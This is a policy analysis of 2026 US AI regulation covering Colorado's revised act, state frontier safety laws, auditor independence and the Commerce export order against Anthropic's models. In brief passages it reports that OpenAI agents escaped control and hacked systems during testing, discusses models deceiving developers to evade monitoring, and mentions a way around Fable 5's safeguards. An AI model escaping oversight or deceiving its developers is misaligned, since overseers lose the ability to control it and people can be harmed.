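Suppose a staffing firm, Cedar Row, uses a supplier's software to rank job applicants in Colorado and began preparing in September 2024. By the end of 2025, it could have written a risk management policy, assessed the software for bias, drafted its public statement and set up a procedure for reporting discrimination to the attorney general. The August 2025 postponement would have given it five more months. In late April 2026, Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) advised employers to prepare as though the June 30 date would hold. That advice was sound under the law at the time, but Colorado repealed the relevant requirements about three weeks later.

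Cedar Row could keep some of its work, but would have to revise most of it. Its notice to applicants can now be a prominent link beside the application form. It needs a new letter, sent within 30 days of a rejection, that explains the software's role and tells applicants how to find out who made the software and what kinds of personal data it used. The new act requires an appeal to a human reviewer where "commercially reasonable", rather than where technically feasible, as the 2024 act did. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and look at the evidence without defaulting to the software's ranking.

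The firm would also need to review its contract with its supplier. When an automated decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, each side is now liable for its own share of the fault, and any clause that makes one side pay for the other's illegal discrimination is void. Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review such contracts immediately. If Cedar Row had accepted a weak product in 2024 because the supplier promised to cover any discrimination claims, that promise may now be worth much less.

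The firm also could not be sure that the act covered its software. A tool that only summarizes résumés is exempt, and one that ranks applicants is probably covered, but much depends on what "materially influence" means. In August the attorney general was still asking for comments on that question and on how to divide duties between businesses and their suppliers, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). The draft rules would also extend obligations to companies in the middle of the supply chain, Byte Back (2026) reported. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, the day the act takes effect, so businesses may have little or no time to adjust.

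The court's pause could also let companies escape penalties for early violations. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 31, 2026, xAI would have until January 28 to request an injunction. If the judge then ruled on June 1, 2027, the attorney general could never pursue violations committed before June 16. The act would be in force from January, but a company that ignored it for more than five months would face no penalty under it and would have saved the compliance costs that Cedar Row paid.

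The bias assessment might still be useful. Hiring discrimination remains illegal in Colorado, rejected applicants can still sue under the older laws, and a firm that has tested its software is more likely to catch a fault before they do. But Cedar Row could have used a cheaper test for this, without the paperwork the 2024 act required.

### Minnesota's ban and Utah's bill

The Justice Department has also backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota over a new state law that bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures of real people. A company that offers such a tool faces penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state Senate passed the ban unanimously, and only one House member opposed it. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, and the law took effect on August 1.

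This time the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views on a case without becoming a party. It argued that the ban "sweeps up constitutional and productive conduct not prohibited under federal law", according to The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. xAI's lawyer gave the example of users who alter pictures of themselves. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since the ban as quoted makes no exception for consent. Minnesota's lawyers answered that, despite xAI's terms of service, the company was reporting tens of thousands of users who created such images.

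On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing, found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win its constitutional argument. The ruling was also a defeat for the Justice Department, as Klasfeld (2026) wrote in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, but it leaves the First Amendment question open. xAI appealed the same day, and the ban remains in force during the appeal.

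Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah, HB 286, cleared a state House committee with no votes against it. In a letter dated February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the state Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill later died in the state Senate. Part of it covered child protection, a subject that the executive order had told advisers to leave to the states when they drafted federal legislation.

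The letter had no legal force, and the state Senate might have dropped the bill anyway. But a Republican legislature had political reasons to listen to a Republican White House, and no judge would review the administration's objections, whereas one did in Minnesota. Fiefia's voters do not seem to have held the bill against him, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He can introduce the bill again when he joins the state Senate in 2027.

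## State frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Utah's frontier AI bill failed, but three larger states have passed frontier AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one now in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois gives companies until 2028 to meet its two most demanding requirements.

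SB 53 was California's second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed a broader bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. SB 53 left out the first bill's section on outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced its text with a version much closer to California's law.

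Illinois followed in 2026 and put audits back in. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with Republican leaders among the sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It may have passed so easily partly because Illinois legislators did not have to decide whether to override other states' laws, the question that divides Congress.

### Who has to comply

All three laws set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as the FRONTIER Act. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a big company counts as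 large.

Tamarack Labs, the invented company that earned $400 million over three years, would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under any of the state laws. It would not need a framework in any of the three states. It would have to report incidents, but no state could fine it for not doing so. The penalty clause in *California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in its database of AI laws, applies only to large developers, as do the penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

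New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts university research. California's law has neither limit, so it may apply to companies outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The geographic limit matters little for a company that sells a chatbot nationwide, because people in New York will use it.

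### What each law requires

A framework must cover the same ten topics in all three states, including how the company decides that a model has a dangerous ability, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company may remove trade secrets and security details from the published version, but must generally describe what it removed and why.

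A large developer that breaks its own framework also risks a fine. But none of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection, so a company can lower that risk by promising less, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer general wording.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
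| Safety framework | Describe the company's approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
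| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Ownership statement and fee | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to make rules | Only to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules | General power, including extra reporting duties | No explicit power |
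| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and none of the laws lets members of the public sue over a missing framework or a late report. Large developers must send each state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### Stolen model weights in three states

Suppose that on April 5, 2027, thieves copy the weights of a model that Tamarack has not yet released but that its staff in San Francisco and New York already use. Tamarack notices the same day. It does not have to tell any of the three states, because under each law the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft alone would start a 72-hour reporting deadline.

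At 9 a.m. on April 19, Tamarack learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital network and that patients were hurt. It now has up to four deadlines.

| Deadline | Whom Tamarack must tell | Law |
|---|---|---|
| April 20, 9 a.m., if the attack still endangers lives | Police or another suitable authority | All three |
| April 22, 9 a.m. | The office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New York |
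| April 22, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Illinois |
| May 4 | California's Office of Emergency Services | California |

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it can protect later victims of a theft but not the first one. Even if Tamarack's security team had been sure on April 5 that the thieves planned to attack a hospital, these laws would not have required a warning.

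California's date is also the least certain. SB 53 counts from when a company discovers an incident but does not define discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies' lawyers to settle on a definition themselves. Tamarack could argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation confirmed the link to the stolen model, perhaps weeks after April 19. New York and Illinois left less room for this argument by counting from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

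If Tamarack's revenue had passed $500 million in 2026, missing the deadlines could cost it up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. Lawyers disagree about whether the total could go higher. IAPP read the state laws as capping it, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the laws do not clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation, so a state might impose several at once. The statutes do not explain how to count violations, so the first court to hear a case would have to decide.

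Tamarack could also face a penalty for the theft itself if it had neglected a security measure that it had promised in its framework. California and New York could sue over that violation in 2027, but Illinois could not, because its framework requirement starts in 2028.

### One compliance program for three states

For frontier developers, the California, New York and Illinois laws are largely the same. The framework topics, the contents of the report on each new model, and the definition of a critical safety incident match almost line by line. Two law firms described the Illinois act differently in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that all three states use "the same core regulatory template", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that the act added to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI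 laws.

The three laws do not conflict, so a large developer could satisfy all of them with one program built to the strictest version of each rule. It would write its framework in the detail New York requires and publish its risk summaries in the machine-readable format Illinois requires. It would send every incident report within 72 hours, using the same text for each state, since all three require the same basic facts. It would file ownership statements in New York and Illinois, pay both states' fees and, starting in 2028, hire an auditor.

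Some duplication would remain. The company would deal with four state offices, two of which would charge it for the cost of supervision. In 2027, Illinois also requires large developers to summarize assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have, but a company with a California framework can use that one. These burdens are modest for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

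All three states let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has recognized as equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this to its whole act if the federal standard also requires independent audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as a floor, a developer could probably satisfy all three states by filing one federal report and sending New York a copy. This weakens the argument that only a federal ceiling can end duplicate reporting. But California and New York may choose not to recognize a federal standard, and companies cannot count on recognition until those states decide.

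California and Illinois favor uniform rules within their own borders. California's law overrides newer local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is stronger as a forecast than as a description of current law. New York's office can add reporting requirements, and California's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California changed its threshold and the other states did not, a company might be covered in one state but not another.

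Differing state rules on how companies build models would cause more trouble than differing rules on disclosure. A developer can easily meet a 48-hour deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another, but training separate versions of a model for California and Illinois would be very expensive, so the strictest state's rule would in practice apply everywhere. So far none of the three laws limits how a company may train a model, though California is now considering such a limit.

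### California's first eleven months

SB 53 has produced more documents than evidence about safety. It requires large developers to publish frameworks, which many already did voluntarily. The legislature said it wanted to make that reporting consistent, but the law has not fully done so. Bullock gives the example of xAI's framework, which is cursory while its competitors' are typically detailed, and he sees no realistic way for California to make the company add more.

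California's attorney general can seek a fine from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document". But SB 53 requires a framework only to describe how the company approaches each topic, so a short paragraph on each may be enough. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the topics, which will give its attorney general a better argument against a thin framework.

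Incident reports are harder to assess because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. According to Mondaq, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system as of February 2026 and was giving developers interim contact details. Its first public summary, with anonymous, combined figures, is due in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge the law, and that is still true of its incident reporting.

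No public case appears to have sought a penalty under SB 53. California's largest action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

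KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Reuters and KPBS describe claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither mentions SB 53.

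The definitions in SB 53 may explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most of the 80 episodes probably did not have to be reported. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Bonta might have used SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the company's framework.

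Bonta can also seek more under the older laws. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while he is asking the court for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to make its testing safe. So a developer that complies with SB 53 can still face a much larger case under general state law.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require outside checks of companies' accounts of their own safety work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the state's audits with the self-reporting that California and New York rely on. In Illinois, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

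The auditor will assess the company's internal controls and check that it has a framework on the required topics and follows it. A company with a weak framework could pass, as it could under the FRONTIER Act's annual audit.

Another concern, which Bullock raises, is that auditors may be lenient. A firm that asks for more documents and writes harsher findings may lose its client to a more lenient one the next year, and the main pressure against leniency would be the fear of a lawsuit after a disaster. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have shown their competence, but no state agency has explicit power to define those terms.

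The act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results. These rules stop a company from buying a particular finding, but it can still replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. There are also few frontier developers, so losing one client could cost an auditor a large share of its business. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in the fall that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

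Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a federal board inspects those auditors' work and can punish them for doing it badly. Illinois has no equivalent for AI auditors.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and the report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Researchers could compare the published reports and notice an auditor that never finds anything wrong. However, the developer makes the redactions, and the act entitles state officials to see only the redacted version. Officials who suspect that a developer has hidden an important finding might have to investigate or sue to see it.

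New York has a general power to make rules, but that power may not let it require audits. The act mentions extra requirements for reporting and publication, and a court might not accept that these include audits. Bullock also doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

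He considers the Illinois act's audit provisions well designed, but he worries that a state government lacks the staff and experience to run a technically complex program for companies based elsewhere. The federal government, he notes, has run such programs for decades.

### The states' reply

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, he argued that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but have been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it in the Daily Herald to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel. Their argument only partly answers Bullock, because a state can be right to act first and still lack the staff to regulate well. New York and Illinois charge large developers to help cover the cost of regulation.

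California has responded more directly to the problem of auditors' independence. In September Newsom signed two laws on the subject, and he has told agencies to put them into effect quickly. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a verification organization or an auditor.

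On November 18 Newsom released recommendations that would make outside verification mandatory. A state agency wrote them with advice from four experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The state would set baseline safety standards, license the verifiers, and revoke the licenses of those that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials assign verifiers to companies. This would remove the incentive Bullock described, because a verifier could no longer lose a client for being demanding.

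UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings, unlike auditors in Illinois. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require companies to report more kinds of incidents.

The state could order an immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. A developer could ask a court to block the order straight away, whereas the FRONTIER Act would usually make the developer wait for a final order. California could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Because many of the largest developers are based there, this limit on how companies build models would affect the whole industry.

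Bullock called the report "excellent", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). His praise is consistent with his criticism of Illinois, since the report proposes the licensing and detailed standards that he found missing there. California also has an advantage over Illinois in supervising companies within its own borders. It would still have to compete with the laboratories for people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, most of whom already work there.

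None of this is binding yet. State legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Section 9 would block the new audit and reporting rules. A developer choosing an auditor for Illinois in 2028 cannot yet tell whether California will accept the same firm, assign a different one, or lose the power to require an auditor.

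## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export laws passed by Congress to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The result was much the same as under California's plan to let officials shut down a dangerous model, which is still only a recommendation. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later.

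### The voluntary review program

On June 2, ten days before the Commerce order, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, after technology executives had gathered for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) attributed the delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be.

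The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a process for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The FRONTIER Act and the state laws use the number of computing operations instead. A developer that chose to take part could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and officials would select those partners together.

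Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence limits only the powers this part creates. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory authority, so Commerce could still use export law without violating the order.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, while the agencies were still designing the program. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

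At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before giving any "foreign person" either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. "Foreign person" covers almost anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's own employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

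Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. That evening the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued for two weeks.

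Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, allowing more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they could vet a hundred institutions but not the public.

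Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments."

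Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and provide computing power for joint research. But the terms Anthropic agreed to with Commerce remain undisclosed, as Spencer Fane noted, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

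### How using a model came to count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which treat some transactions inside the United States as exports. For example, a company that gives controlled source code to a foreign engineer in Chicago has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

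BIS can also notify a single company by private letter that it now needs a license. The rules call this an "is informed" notice, and it takes effect without the public comment period that a new regulation would normally need. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Lutnick cited two powers in his letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new because Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item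 and giving someone remote access to it as an export.

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the lawyer receives a summary, but not the model's weights or source code. The order is lawful as written only if this exchange is an export of Fable 5.

BIS's past positions count against that reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because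 Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

Commerce could argue that access to a model can amount to slow copying through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules already face a similar problem with ordinary software, since a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the rules still don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

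Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology in their own right. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify, but the Toronto contract summary would not. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also did not rely on this theory, since Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not specify any kind of answer.

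The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries that does not include Canada. Commerce might argue that a user in Toronto could pass the model's answers to Beijing, but so could a user in Ohio, whom the order did not restrict.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company had. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have refused because it doubted the evidence. In either case, the formal notice came less than two hours before the deadline.

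The company also got little explanation. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had given no basis for the restrictions, while Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that he had cited the danger of use by foreign military intelligence. The two reports are consistent if Lutnick repeated the legal test for a license requirement without giving facts showing that the models met it. Anthropic's statement that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern supports this reading.

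Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters don't need their approval. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that CAISI, the Commerce office that tests models, makes that kind of assessment.

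Lutnick explained how to apply for a license but set no end date for the requirement. The June 30 letter that ended the restrictions includes no criteria for reimposing them and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers had even less say. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 and sued on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed most of the harm Legion wanted the court to stop.

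Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency-order procedure, Anthropic would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, then a hearing and a decision within 40 days. The secretary would also have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, a far stricter test than the one Lutnick used. But the bill's procedure would not necessarily have been faster, since Anthropic negotiated an end to the order in 18 days.

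### The 2025 rule on model weights

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of export law, and Rozenshtein called it the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Both claims are correct, but Commerce had already written an export rule for AI models in January 2025.

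That rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It mostly concerned chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The requirement covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Closed models less powerful than the best open model were exempt. American companies could send weights to most countries without a license if the recipient stored them securely, but not to China or Russia.

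BIS gave companies 120 days to prepare for the AI diffusion rule, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. They would have had to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement came almost four months after Trump returned to office, so Rozenshtein is wrong that he rescinded the rule immediately.

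The announcement did not repeal the rule, because BIS still had to publish a regulation to do that. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the rule's worldwide license requirement for advanced chips was still in the regulations in April 2026, although the administration was enforcing it only for certain countries. The control on model weights may also have remained in the regulations.

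The June order was the first control on AI models that Commerce enforced, and the first to cover people who only use a model. The 2025 rule would not have affected the lawyer in Toronto, because Anthropic was not sending anyone a copy of the weights. The administration had objected in 2025 that the rule would burden companies with new requirements, but thirteen months later it imposed a broader restriction on one company, Anthropic, without giving it time to prepare.

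### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

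OpenAI complied, opening GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the Anthropic order, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not crossed the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but not a working one. OpenAI said it had accepted a phased release because the review program that Trump ordered on June 2 did not exist yet.

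Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the testing but objected to the restrictions on who could use the model. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote on X, according to CNA. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* used milder wording, saying that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Fortune reported that OpenAI submitted names for approval. That is closer to a veto than to picking customers, but a veto still lets the government decide which businesses get a powerful tool before their competitors do. The June 2 order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

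CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

That is legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that laboratories now know BIS can restrict access to a model whose developer skips the June 2 process, S&P Global reported. Still, fear of an export order was probably not OpenAI's only motive, because the company had begun discussing the release with the administration before June 12.

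| | 2025 rule on weights | June 12 order | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Exports of the weights of powerful closed models | Foreign nationals' access to two named models | Who could use one model first |
| Developers affected | All above the threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Time to prepare | 120 days | About 90 minutes | Talks before the launch |
| Legal force | Regulation, never enforced against developers | Order with criminal and civil penalties | None |
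| How it ended | Commerce dropped it two days before companies had to comply | Commerce lifted it after 18 days and can reimpose it | OpenAI announced a public launch after more testing |

### A security response or licensing without a statute

The case for the order starts with the models' abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so only those safeguards keep the public from using these abilities. If they failed badly, the government could not undo the resulting attacks, and it could not spend months writing a regulation before acting. Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record gives some factual support to the concern about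 foreign military intelligence.

The evidence for this case is weak. Anthropic tested the reported flaw and found that several less capable public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results without any workaround. It also says that CAISI tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in these conclusions, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published an assessment that contradicts these claims. Acting before checking may have been reasonable for a few days, but keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks is harder to defend.

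Critics also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried earlier in the year to brand the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, saying it proved the Pentagon was right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". The request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about models with these abilities. But it also weakens the government's position, because Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties instead of a request.

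The objection that this was licensing without a statute applies regardless of the motive or how serious the flaw was. Congress had not decided that Commerce could control who uses an AI model, nor had it set a standard for when Commerce should. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

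Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Dario Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. In its June 12 statement, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein, who considered the order's legal basis at least plausible, also thought Congress would have to set the standards if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

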